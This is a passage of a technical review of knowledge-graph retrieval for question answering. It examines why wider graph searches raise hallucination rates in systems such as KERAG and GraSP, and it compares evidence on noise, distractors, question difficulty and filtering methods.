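*Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (Wang, Wang and Yu, 2026) introduces a system called GraSP and tests it with subgraphs of one, two or three hops, using the same depth for every question in each test. At each hop, GraSP ranks the neighbouring triples by their similarity to the question and keeps only the top few entities. A neural network then converts the subgraph into input for a small language model, which picks out the relevant entities and relations. GPT-5.2 uses these to write the answer.

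The scores below are Hits@1, the percentage of questions for which the system's first answer is correct.

| Question set | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 79.1 | 82.6 | 76.5 |
| WebQSP | 90.9 | 93.6 | 86.0 |
| WebQuestions | 82.0 | 84.3 | 80.2 |
| GrailQA | 81.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |

Searching two hops gave the best results on all four datasets, scoring 2 to 4 points higher than one hop. Three hops scored 4 to 8 points lower than two, which was worse than searching only one. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from the extra entities and relations.

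GraSP's result looks different from KERAG's, where the third hop did little harm. This is probably because KERAG takes a third hop only when its planner selects one, while GraSP's three-hop setting applies to every question, including those that one hop would have answered. Think-on-Graph, which uses path search, kept improving up to four hops, but it follows so few paths that its input grows much more slowly.

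GraSP's results are limited evidence about hallucination for two reasons. Hits@1 doesn't separate missing answers from wrong ones, so the fall at three hops could be partly a rise in M. The number of hops also applies to each round of retrieval, not to the whole search. If GPT-5.2 judges the evidence insufficient, it can start another round from a new entity, so even the one-hop version can reach facts several hops from the topic entity. This probably makes the benefit of the second hop look smaller than it would in a system that searches once.

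How much a second hop helps also depends on the task. *SurveyGraph* (2026) describes a system that uses a graph of research papers to write academic surveys. In a test on eight runs, going from one hop to two raised the share of core papers found only from 37.3% to 38.8%, while the number of links followed rose nearly tenfold, from about 244 to 2,359. The team kept one hop as the default. A second hop helps much more on CRAG, where more than half the questions need one.

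### Answers that models already know

CRAG dates from 2024, so results from later models are harder to interpret. A model trained after the questions appeared may already know the answers, or may at least have read more about the events they cover. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* by giving CRAG's movie and sports questions to three Qwen models without retrieval.

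| Model | Training data ends | Movies | Sports | Movies, fast-changing facts | Sports, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4% | 16.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3% | 23.8% | 15.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 43.9% | 32.7% | 22.3% | 27.4% |

Accuracy on sports doubled between the oldest model and the newest, even though the newest has fewer than half as many parameters. One question asks for the latest film Denis Villeneuve was involved in. The two older models answered *Dune* (2021), and Qwen3 correctly answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024).

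Lin and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain gains this large, because the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, rose by only 6.7%. That comparison is weak because LMArena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage rise means little. The 84-point gap implies that people would prefer the newest model about 62% of the time. The results on fast-changing facts are better evidence, since a model can't work out a recent match result by reasoning. But Qwen2.5 also improved on these, and its training data ends before March 2024, the date Lin and colleagues give for the questions. Its gain must therefore come from fresher or better-remembered facts rather than from having seen the benchmark.

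In a comparison of search widths, this kind of knowledge mostly hides the benefit of searching further. A model that remembers which film earned the most can answer after one hop, so the second hop appears to add nothing. Such knowledge could also inflate H. If a director has released another film since 2024, a newer model may name that film as the latest, which would be wrong under CRAG's answer key.

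This problem affects the published ablations less, because each compares versions of a system that use the same models. Memory alone can't produce a 14.5-point gain in KERAG or a 24.1-point gain in CacheRAG, but it can affect comparisons between the two systems. With no retrieval, DeepSeek-V3 answered 40.0% of the 578 questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 30.6%. Some of CacheRAG's higher accuracy may therefore come from its model's memory.

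### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated KERAG's hop comparison on 2026 models while counting right, missing and wrong answers separately. GraSP used GPT-5.2 but measured only right answers. Two other experiments on fairly recent models come close to such a repeat in different ways.

To get around the memory problem, Lin and colleagues built a new benchmark of 2,869 questions in three fields from recent research papers. In one test, they gave seven models only the unfiltered one-hop neighbourhoods of the entities in each question. Accuracy was lower than with no retrieval in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and field. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on questions about artificial intelligence fell from 37.8% to 27.6%. In biology, however, six of the seven models improved.

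Lin and colleagues attribute the falls to noise, but their breakdown by question type suggests that missing answers played a large part. With Qwen2.5-72B, adding the neighbourhoods raised accuracy on single-hop questions in all three fields. Accuracy fell mainly on counterfactual questions, which ask what would change if some fact were different. In artificial intelligence, it fell from 68% to 8% on these questions, and the team found that the model often became too cautious and replied "I don't know". That drop more than accounts for the model's overall fall in that field. So a loss of accuracy after adding graph facts doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination.

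Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested how much extra material matters when the prompt already contains the answer. The study used 125 questions about Wikidata and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Canedo used a correct database query to identify the triples needed to reach each answer (the answer path), then varied how many other triples the prompt included. The study scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1. Average scores were 0.752, 0.737 and 0.730 across three sizes, from the answer path alone up to 200 triples, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

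This is some reason to think that a wider search would increase hallucination less in newer models than it did in KERAG. But F1 doesn't separate wrong answers from missing ones, and a small rise in H would be hard to detect with 125 questions. The prompts also had a much smaller share of irrelevant triples than a wide search would normally produce. Canedo's standard prompts contained 50 triples, of which an average of 23 belonged to the answer path. Two full hops from an entity with 30 triples could return 930, of which the summariser might need only a handful.

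## Why does more retrieved material lead to more wrong answers?

Sun and colleagues attribute the rise in KERAG's hallucination rate (H) to retrieval noise. A wider search certainly brings in more irrelevant facts, but other things change with it, and any of these could raise H:

- The search finds related material without the answer in it, and the model answers anyway instead of replying "I don't know".
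- The search finds the answer along with distractors, and the model picks a distractor.
- The search goes to a wrong entity at one hop, so everything it collects from there on is about the wrong thing.
- The questions that only a wide search can answer are harder, and the model gets more of them wrong even when it has all the facts.

The remedies differ. A filter can remove distractors, for example, but it can't make a question easier.

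### Where KERAG's errors occurred

In an error analysis by Sun and colleagues, KERAG's exhaustive retrieval found the necessary information for 96.7% of the 578 CRAG questions, or about 559. The summariser answered 75.7% of those correctly, which gives the 423 right answers and the overall accuracy of 73.2%. Retrieval therefore failed on only about 19 questions, while the system gave 117 wrong answers. Even if it answered all 19 wrongly, the other 98 wrong answers (84%) came from questions where the summariser had the information it needed.

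So missing information, whether the search stopped short or followed the wrong entity, can explain at most 19 of KERAG's wrong answers. It is even less likely to explain the *rise* in H. About 330 of the questions probably need a second hop, so missing information should have been a much bigger problem for the one-hop version.

This reasoning depends on what counts as a successful retrieval. If retrieval success was measured as generously for CRAG as for Head2Tail, some of the 98 wrong answers may have come from material that named the answer but didn't show that it was the answer. Still, most of KERAG's errors appear to come from misusing information it had found.

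### Answering without enough material

Other systems find the answer much less often than KERAG does, so what their models do without it matters more. Joren, Zhang and colleagues studied this with retrieved text in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They define context as sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. That answer doesn't have to be correct, so a program can check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer. In the film example, the four titles are insufficient until the director's roles and the earnings are added. The context would still be sufficient if a typo listed Film C's earnings as 600 million, but it would then support a wrong answer.

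The facts also have to connect. A text that says Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to answer where Bob was born. It would be enough if it also said that all of her children were born there.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, after finding that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then tested several models on about 1,450 questions from FreshQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, with up to 6,000 tokens of retrieved text per question. A language model sorted the replies into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations.

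Adding retrieved text made the models decline fewer questions. The share they declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any related text may make a model more confident.

The falls alone don't prove this, since many of the questions had become answerable and the models were right to stop declining them. The starting points are also hard to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question, though it surely knew some of the answers, so it was probably reacting to the wording of the prompt. The questions with insufficient context, which made up 55.4% of the MuSiQue sample, are better evidence. All the models answered many of these wrongly instead of declining, and Gemma 2 27B, the smallest model, had particular trouble.

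However, the models answered 35% to 62% of the insufficient cases correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance. In others, the text supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest in training. For example, one question was which role the star of a certain film had played in *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, which a model could have learned in training. Declining to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers, so Joren and colleagues use both sufficiency and the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer.

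These models date from 2024. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) provides a more recent measurement on graphs. It describes a program built to detect wrong answers drawn from knowledge graphs. To collect examples, the researchers gave Llama-4-Scout, a 2025 model, a small subgraph for each question and had it either choose its answers from the entities in the subgraph or reply "unknown". The questions came from WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG, a set of Polish questions about Wikidata.

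| Question set | Answer in the subgraph | Declined when the answer was absent | Declined when the answer was present | Share of proposed answers wrong when the answer was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 63.0% | 39.1% | 3.6% | 38.7% |
| CWQ | 39.9% | 55.4% | 11.2% | 42.4% |
| PUGG | 47.7% | 39.6% | 1.0% | 42.5% |

The model declined questions far more often when the answer was absent from the subgraph, but it still answered about half of those questions. Every such answer was wrong because the model could only choose from entities in the subgraph. Multiplying the rates shows that between 22% and 32% of all questions got a wrong answer in this way. The rule against using other entities makes this worse than it would be in a system like KERAG, where a model can instead use what it learned in training.

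These figures also imply that finding the answer should *lower* H in this system. When the answer was absent, the model gave wrong answers to between 45% and 61% of questions. When the answer was present, it answered nearly every question and about 40% of its proposed answers were wrong, which is roughly 37% to 42% of questions. (The comparison is rough, because Sawczyn and colleagues appear to count each proposed answer separately, and a question can have several.)

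KERAG, by contrast, already declined most of the questions it didn't get right before it searched further. Its one-hop version failed to answer 239 questions correctly and declined 174 of them (73%). That left few wrong answers for a wider search to correct and many declined questions that could become wrong answers. So the same extra hop could lower H in a system that often guesses but raise it in one that usually declines.

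### How distractors mislead a model

In the film example, the home earnings of Film B and the 200 million of Film D could both lead a model to the wrong film. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, developed a way to measure how misleading a passage of text is. They give a model a question *q* and a passage *p* that doesn't contain the answer, and instruct it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to do so:

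DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A score near 0 means the model almost always recognises the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means it almost always answers. A model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory also gets a high score, so the score doesn't purely measure whether the passage misled the model. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to rank passages for the same question, since the model's memory should affect all of those passages about equally.

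They collected passages in several ways. They ran an ordinary search of Wikipedia and removed passages that contained the answer. They also ran a modified search that subtracts the answer's vector (the list of numbers that represents its meaning) from the question's, to find text related to the question but not to the answer. In addition, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write misleading passages. For a question about which film features the song "On the Road Again", Claude wrote in one passage that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B then named that film, even though its input also contained a passage with the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

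The main test used seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Given only a passage with the answer, they got 78.5% to 84.1% of questions right. Adding one passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points if its distracting effect was below 0.2, and by 5.9 to 11.5 points if it was above 0.8. In the latter case, Llama-3.3-70B had the smallest loss, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model that KERAG trains as its summariser, lost 6.7 points. The models tended to find the same passages distracting, which suggests that the effect depends a lot on the passage itself.

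A better retriever returns fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones it does return are more distracting to the language model. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and adding a reranker (a second model that rescores the top results) made the top few more distracting still. The search system ranks an irrelevant passage highly only if it resembles an answer, and that resemblance is likely to mislead the language model too.

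The same thing could easily happen in graph search. CacheRAG and GraSP both rank relations or triples by how similar they are to the question. For a question about worldwide earnings, that ranking would first remove harmless noise, such as running times, and keep domestic earnings. Neighbourhood search, as in KERAG, keeps both.

The losses in this test are probably close to a worst case for a single passage. The researchers selected hard passages for how strongly they mislead, and some came from a model instructed to write misleading text. The test also measured only whether a reply contained the right answer, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect missing answers rather than wrong ones.

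Newer models seem less affected. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tested whether distractors do more harm than the same amount of unrelated text. They took 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents to the source. The added documents were either on the same topic but didn't contain the answer, or were documents of similar length from other questions' sets. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

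| Model | Source alone | Two on the topic | Two unrelated | Four on the topic | Four unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

For gpt-5-mini, documents on the same topic did more harm than unrelated ones, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined both sizes. For grok-4.3, same-topic documents did more harm than unrelated ones only when four were added. Gemini-3.5-flash barely changed. The largest loss in the table is 6.2 points, even though four extra documents more than tripled the length of the input.

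This test has the same limitation here. The prompt allowed the reply "Not answerable", but the judge marked such replies as incorrect, so part of the loss could come from models that gave this reply when they couldn't find the answer.

Distraction may also explain some of KERAG's wrong answers on Head2Tail, where H was 6.7% for popular entities, 4.5% for middling ones and 3.5% for obscure ones. Popular entities have the most facts around them, which Sun and colleagues think overloads the summariser, though they also blame ambiguous names. With 375 questions in each group, the gap between popular and obscure entities is about 12 wrong answers, only just more than chance would normally produce. On CRAG, H was also highest for popular entities and lowest for obscure ones, but it was already highest for popular entities with a one-hop search and rose least for them when the search widened.

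### A wrong entity early in the search

Suppose the question is who wrote the music for the director's highest-earning film. If the search wrongly picks Film D at the first step, it then retrieves Film D's composer. Every triple it returns is true, so the summariser has no sign of the mistake.

Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, examined this problem in graphs that language models build by extracting triples from text. Such graphs contain two broad kinds of error, with different effects on a search:

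- Some triples are wrong but plausible. The relation may be too general, belong to a different entity, or say the reverse of what the text says. A search that follows one of these ends up at the wrong entity and continues from there, which Ma and colleagues call retrieval drift.
- Some triples are missing, or lack a detail such as a date. A search that ranks its options will still pick the best of what is available, even if nothing there supports the next step. The result looks like a complete chain of evidence but isn't one. Ma and colleagues call this retrieval hallucination.

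"Hallucination" here describes a fault in the search, whereas H counts wrong answers. The model may still decline to answer after a search with this fault.

The system they propose, CS-RAG, first breaks a question into single steps, such as "*Apollo 13* – nominated for – ?award". At each step it finds candidate triples next to the known entity and scores how well they fit the step. It then converts the scores into probabilities and calculates an effective number of candidates:

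N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

If three candidates are equally likely, N is 3. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, N is about 1.2. A low N means the scores clearly favour one candidate, so CS-RAG uses the entities it has found as starting points for the next step. If N is above a threshold (between 1.5 and 2.0 in the main tests, depending on the question set), CS-RAG stops following the graph at that step and looks up relevant passages in the original text instead.

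Ma and colleagues had five models build the graphs and compared CS-RAG with four other systems. The table shows some of the results on HotpotQA, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Model that built the graph | HippoRAG2 | NeuroPath | CS-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 12.9 | 21.7 | 51.6 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 31.2 | 37.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.7 | 51.5 | 54.3 |

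With a good graph, the three systems scored within 4 points of each other. With the graph from the smallest model, CS-RAG lost fewer than 3 points, while the other two lost 30 to 38. A bad graph can do a lot of damage to a multi-hop search, though CS-RAG's advantage probably comes partly from its access to the original text. Switching off the check lowered CS-RAG's score from 54.3 to 50.3 on the GPT-4o-mini graph, but this also switched off the text lookup, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

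The threshold results are more direct evidence on whether the amount of material matters. Raising the threshold on HotpotQA from 1.2 to 2.8 let CS-RAG continue through the graph at 83.4% of steps instead of 20.4%. The evidence given to the answering model fell from about 2,000 tokens to 800, and exact matches fell from 57.7% to 47.6%. Both also fell on MuSiQue, while exact matches on a third question set were highest in the middle of the threshold range. So on two of the three sets, the models did best with the most material, as long as it didn't come from a chain of doubtful steps.

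This kind of error probably matters less in KERAG. A neighbourhood search keeps every film, so it can't pick the wrong one halfway through, but it can still start from the wrong topic entity. On Head2Tail, KERAG identified the right entity for 95.7% of questions and retrieved the answer for 95.2%, so a wrong starting point could explain most of its retrieval failures there. In an extreme example that Canedo gives from another set of graph facts, the question was where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, and the material was about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. But a search that starts from the wrong entity is wrong at one hop as well as at three, so a wrong start can't explain much of a rise in H from one hop to three.

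### Questions that are harder to answer

A one-hop search can answer a question about a film's release date, and the summariser only has to copy a value. The film question needs two hops, and even with a clean table the summariser has to exclude Film D, compare three figures and pick the largest. When a wider search lets a system attempt harder questions like this one, H can rise even without distraction.

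This would fit KERAG's results well. With a one-hop search, 84% of its answers were right, but of the net gain in answers from searching further, only about 62% were right. Harder questions would produce such a gap even if the extra material did not make the system worse at questions it could already answer.

Canedo's results on Wikidata questions provide some independent support. The prompts contained 50 triples, including those on the answer path. On questions from the same set, the models averaged an F1 score of 0.823 for one-hop questions and 0.567 for two-hop questions. Part of the gap arose because the prompts for 6 of the 36 two-hop questions lacked part of the answer, but even if those six had all scored zero, the other 30 would have averaged only 0.68. Scores fell further at three and four hops, but those questions came from a different set and their prompts contained the full answer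 much less often.

Canedo also tried removing all the irrelevant material. The models answered each multi-hop question one step at a time, seeing only the correct triples for that step and the answer to the previous one. F1 was 0.520, lower than the 0.578 they achieved with the full 50 triples. Splitting the question up seems to have done more harm than the irrelevant triples did. Removing irrelevant material doesn't guarantee a right answer, though some of these prompts also lacked part of the answer.

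There are two reasons to doubt that difficulty explains all the extra errors. First, needing more facts doesn't always lead to more errors. KERAG's H was 11.7% on comparison questions, which involve two entities, against 20.2% overall, though most comparison questions offer only two options, so the model can often guess right. Second, when CacheRAG searched further on the same 578 questions, it gave 139 more right answers and only 12 more wrong ones. If difficulty is the cause, its effect must depend heavily on which model does the summarising.

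### Evidence that extra triples do little harm

The strongest evidence against blaming noise also comes from Canedo, whose study covers 16 experiments and 30,841 trials. In the most relevant experiment, every prompt contained 50 triples, including the answer path. The other triples were at first real facts about entities close to the one in the question. Canedo then replaced a growing share of them with facts from the material for an unrelated question, and tested four models on all 125 questions.

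| Share of the other triples replaced | F1 | Share of cited triples that were in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.579 | 91.4% |
| 25% | 0.584 | 90.2% |
| 50% | 0.583 | 89.3% |
| All | 0.583 | 88.8% |

Replacing all of them changed F1 by 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.019 to +0.031. The result was similar for the 48 questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, so the models weren't simply ignoring the prompt. Scattering the answer path through the prompt changed F1 by only 0.006, and going from 50 triples to 200 changed it by only 0.007.

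Canedo removed the answer path by replacing the whole prompt with another question's triples. When the models were told to use only the facts provided, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005. When they were also allowed to use their own knowledge, it fell from 0.627 to 0.231, and nearly all of the remaining score came from questions they could already answer from memory.

The instruction to use only the provided facts also lowered F1 when the prompt contained no graph triples, from 0.299 when the models could use their own knowledge to 0.035. Canedo at first concluded that graph facts made answers worse on three-hop and four-hop questions, but withdrew the finding because only the prompts with facts had included the instruction. A similar effect might explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval in the earlier study.

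It is unclear whether the instruction makes answers worse when the prompt contains the right facts, because the instruction also changed the format of the replies. Measured F1 either fell by 0.045 or rose by 0.039, depending on how the scoring program parsed the replies.

The replacement experiment is a useful test of distraction because facts about nearby entities are more likely to mislead than facts about unrelated ones. If the nearby facts had been distracting the models much, replacing them should have raised F1 noticeably, but the confidence interval makes a gain of more than about 0.03 unlikely. So ordinary neighbouring facts seem to make these models miss few right answers, at least in prompts this small.

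F1 can't show changes in H. If extra triples led a model to give a wrong answer where it would have declined, its score on that question would stay at about zero. Many of KERAG's extra wrong answers probably arose this way. Canedo reports a "hallucination rate", but it is the share of cited triples that don't match anything in the prompt.

The prompts were also cleaner than those from a real wide search, since on average nearly half of the triples were on the answer path. Canedo didn't choose the other triples to mislead, so many prompts may have contained no misleading fact like Film B's home earnings. Going from the answer path alone to 25 triples changed F1 by −0.016, with an interval from −0.075 to +0.029, so the test doesn't rule out a loss of several points.

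Another study found that a graph can help even when some of its facts are wrong. Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, wrote open-ended questions that need paragraph-long answers, such as why Nixon resigned in 1974. For each question, they took the two-hop neighbourhood in DBpedia and cut it from an average of 8,213 links to 152. They then damaged the graphs by swapping the relations of two triples, replacing a relation with a similar but incorrect one, redirecting a link to the wrong entity, or deleting links.

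Sui and colleagues measured hallucination by breaking each reply into individual claims and checking them against Wikipedia or Google search results. They report that using a graph reduced hallucination even when part of the graph was corrupt. This is encouraging for retrieval in general, but the comparison was with a model that had no graph, so it doesn't show that a wide search is as safe as a narrow one. Their measure also differs from H, because it is the share of unsupported claims within replies rather than the share of questions answered wrongly, and a long reply can contain one false claim among many true ones.

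### How much of the rise is noise?

Noise probably explains part of KERAG's 9-point rise in H, but it may well be the smaller part. Switching off KERAG's filter raised H by only 3 points, so the noise it removes has a limited effect. The results on distracting passages give a rough idea of how much the remaining noise could matter. A hard distractor lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 6.7 points. At that rate, adding one hard distractor in every wider search would mean about 39 lost correct answers in 578 questions, compared with KERAG's 52 extra wrong answers. Most searches presumably add less misleading material, though some may add several distractors.

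Noise does more damage when a system searches further than a question requires. GraSP did worse at three hops than at one on the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the drop. But some of the correct answers it lost may have gone missing rather than been replaced by wrong ones, as seems to have happened in Lin and colleagues' tests of one-hop neighbourhoods.

No published experiment seems to have separated noise from difficulty while counting right, missing and wrong answers. It wouldn't be hard to do. The same model would answer the same multi-hop questions under the same instructions, with four versions of the input:

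| Input | What the hallucination rate would measure |
|---|---|
| The answer path only | Errors in combining the right facts |
| The answer path and many unrelated triples | The same errors, plus the effect of a longer input |
| The answer path and the rest of the neighbourhood, at the same length | The same again, plus the effect of distractors |
| The neighbourhood with the answer path removed | Answers given without enough material |

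If H were already close to 20% with the answer path alone, difficulty would be the main cause and filters would help little. If H were low with the answer path and rose only with the full neighbourhood, distractors would be the cause. KERAG's 578 questions would be enough to detect a 9-point effect, but not one of 2 or 3 points.

An easier first step would be to split KERAG's existing results by the number of hops each question needs. Questions that need only one hop don't get harder when the search widens, so any extra wrong answers among them must come from the added material. But this test would be weak, because KERAG's planner is meant to stop after one hop on those questions. For the test to be informative, the system would have to retrieve the second hop for every question, regardless of the planner's decision.

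## Can a filter remove the noise without removing the answer?

A filter has to separate distractors from necessary facts before the system knows the answer. In the film example, the outcome depends on which relation it drops:

| Relation dropped | What the summariser loses | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Harmless noise | Film A |
| Home earnings | The figure that makes Film B look best | Film A |
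| Produced | Film D | Film A |
| Worldwide earnings | The figures that decide the question | "I don't know", or Film B |
| Directed | Films A, B and C | Film D |

Dropping "produced" helps only because the question is about films she directed. If the question were about every film she worked on, dropping it would remove the right answer, Film D.

If the filter drops the worldwide earnings, the model may leave the question unanswered. But if the home earnings are still there, the model may compare those instead and name Film B. A bad filter can therefore raise H as well as M.

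### Relations, triples or passages

KERAG filters at the earliest possible point, during planning, before it fetches any data. At that stage a system has only the names and descriptions of relations. Filtering then takes little compute, but it can't remove a single misleading value without dropping the whole relation.

After the search, a filter can judge each triple or each path separately. For example, it could keep Film A's earnings and drop Film D's. But it has to score far more items, and any scoring error can remove a necessary fact.

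Systems that search text can filter passages, or the sentences within them. In *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023) trained a model to pick out useful sentences. For each training question, they used the known answer to find the most useful sentence in the retrieved text. Depending on the task, this was a sentence that contained the answer, shared many words with it, or made a language model more likely to produce it. They then trained the filter to pick out that sentence without being given the answer.

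The filter shortened prompts by 44% to 64% and improved results on all six tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple questions, exact matches rose by 4.3 points with one answering model and 8.6 with another. On HotpotQA, where questions need several facts, F1 rose by only 1.0 and 1.3 points. One likely reason is that the filter's training examples kept only one sentence each. Another is that the top passage came from a relevant article for only 17% of HotpotQA questions, and the filter can't add facts that the search missed.

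### KERAG's two filters

KERAG has two ways of filtering relations. On CRAG, the language model that plans the search does the filtering, and Sun and colleagues say it excludes only relations that are "absolutely irrelevant".

Their prompts instead ask the model which functions are relevant. The finance prompt lists seven functions, covering such things as share prices, dividends and market capitalisation, and tells the model to call one at a time. The difference matters because overlooking a relation can remove the answer if the model is naming relevant relations, but leaves some extra noise in the input if it is naming irrelevant ones.

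The second filter ranks relations by similarity. KERAG uses it on Head2Tail and several other question sets, but not on CRAG. It removes the topic entity's name from the question, converts the remaining words and each relation into vectors, and keeps the 30 relations closest to the question. Head2Tail questions start with an average of 53.2 relations, so the filter drops at least 44% of the relations overall.

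This cut seems to do little harm, since KERAG's recall on Head2Tail was only half a percentage point below the share of questions for which it found the right topic entity. If Sun and colleagues measured recall after filtering, the filter removed the answer to at most about six of the 1,125 questions. But most Head2Tail questions ask for a single fact, and the relation's name is often close to the question's wording. Similarity is less reliable when a question needs an intermediate step that it doesn't mention, such as looking up a company's ticker symbol.

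### What the filter changed in KERAG's answers

Sun and colleagues also ran KERAG without its filter on the 578 CRAG questions. The question counts in brackets are calculated from the published rates.

| | Without the filter | With the filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (A) | 72.1% (417) | 73.2% (423) | +6 questions |
| Missing rate (M) | 4.7% (27) | 6.6% (38) | +11 questions |
| Hallucination rate (H) | 23.2% (134) | 20.2% (117) | −17 questions |
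| Truthfulness score (T) | 0.490 | 0.529 | +0.039 |

The filter reduced wrong answers by 17, but right answers rose by only 6. Missing answers rose by the other 11, so the filter mostly made the system decline questions rather than answer them correctly.

The extra missing answers may have arisen because the filter removed facts that the summariser needed, or because it removed only distractors, so that the model now answers "I don't know" where it would have guessed from them. Only the second would be an improvement, but M rises in either case. KERAG's retrieval missed the necessary information for about 19 questions in total, so if that count was made after filtering, the filter can't have removed the answer from more than about 19.

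H was lower with the filter by 5 questions for popular entities, 8 for middling ones and 4 for obscure ones. Of the 11 extra missing answers, 7 were about obscure entities, where the model has less knowledge of its own to use. These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion.

Even the overall fall in H could be due to chance. If the two runs were independent samples, the margin of error on the 3-point difference would be about ±4.7 points. But both versions answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more suitable. McNemar's test, the usual choice, ignores every question that was wrong in both runs or in neither. It compares the number that were wrong only without the filter with the number that were wrong only with it. The difference must be 17, but the two numbers could be large or small:

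| Wrong only without the filter | Wrong only with the filter | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | Below 0.01% |
| 30 | 13 | About 1% |
| 50 | 33 | About 8% |

The result would be statistically significant at the 5% level if no more than about 65 questions changed between wrong and not wrong. Sun and colleagues publish only the totals, but anyone with both sets of answers could run the test in minutes.

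Even if the result were significant, the filter's effect would be modest. It would lower H by about 3 points, whereas searching beyond one hop raised it by 9. Changes to the summariser have a much larger effect than the filter does.

### Filtering by graph structure

Some filters score an entity by its position in the graph. PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, estimates how often someone who followed links at random would land on each node. A filter can average these scores along each path and drop the paths with the lowest averages. But a well-connected entity isn't necessarily relevant to the question. In the film example, the country where the films were made would have a high score, while a value such as "120 million" might have only one link.

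*Democratizing GraphRAG* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, removing the 1% of entities that appear in the most documents. The share of relevant material in the top ten results hardly changed. On HotpotQA, total search time fell from 485 seconds to 351, mostly because of this cut. The removed entities were apparently too general for the search to need them.

A graph neural network learns to score nodes from questions with known answers. Each node starts with a vector representing its text, and in every round the network updates that vector with information from neighbouring nodes. After two rounds, a node's score can reflect facts two links away. GNN-RAG uses such a network to choose paths for the language model. However, Canedo found that extra triples did little harm and sees no evidence that such pruning makes answers more accurate.

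Guo, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration*, compared several filters directly. Their own system, GraphRAG-FI, has two parts. The filtering part works in two stages:

1. The language model reads all the retrieved paths, and the system records how much attention the model pays to each one. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input affects the output. In an earlier test, paths that contained the answer received more attention than the others. The system keeps roughly the top 40 to 50.
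2. A language model selects the most useful of these. The prompt lists its selections as "high priority" and the rest as "additional" paths.

The second stage therefore removes nothing. If the model makes a bad selection, the answer may still be among the additional paths.

The integration part has the model answer each question twice, once with the graph and once from memory. It keeps answers from the graph if the model gives them a probability of at least 0.4 to 0.5, keeps answers from memory only if the probability is 1, and combines the two lists. Guo and colleagues added this step because the model did better without retrieval on 17% of questions in a preliminary test.

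They tried the filters with three retrievers: RoG, GNN-RAG and SubgraphRAG, which supplies separate triples instead of whole paths. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the output included a correct answer.

| Retriever and question set | No filter | Similarity | PageRank | GraphRAG-FI, filter only | GraphRAG-FI, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 86.7 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
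| RoG, CWQ | 61.9 | 61.6 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| GNN-RAG, WebQSP | 90.1 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
| GNN-RAG, CWQ | 69.1 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 76.9 | 72.7 | 61.8 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 53.9 | 52.1 | 46.8 | 58.8 | 59.0 |

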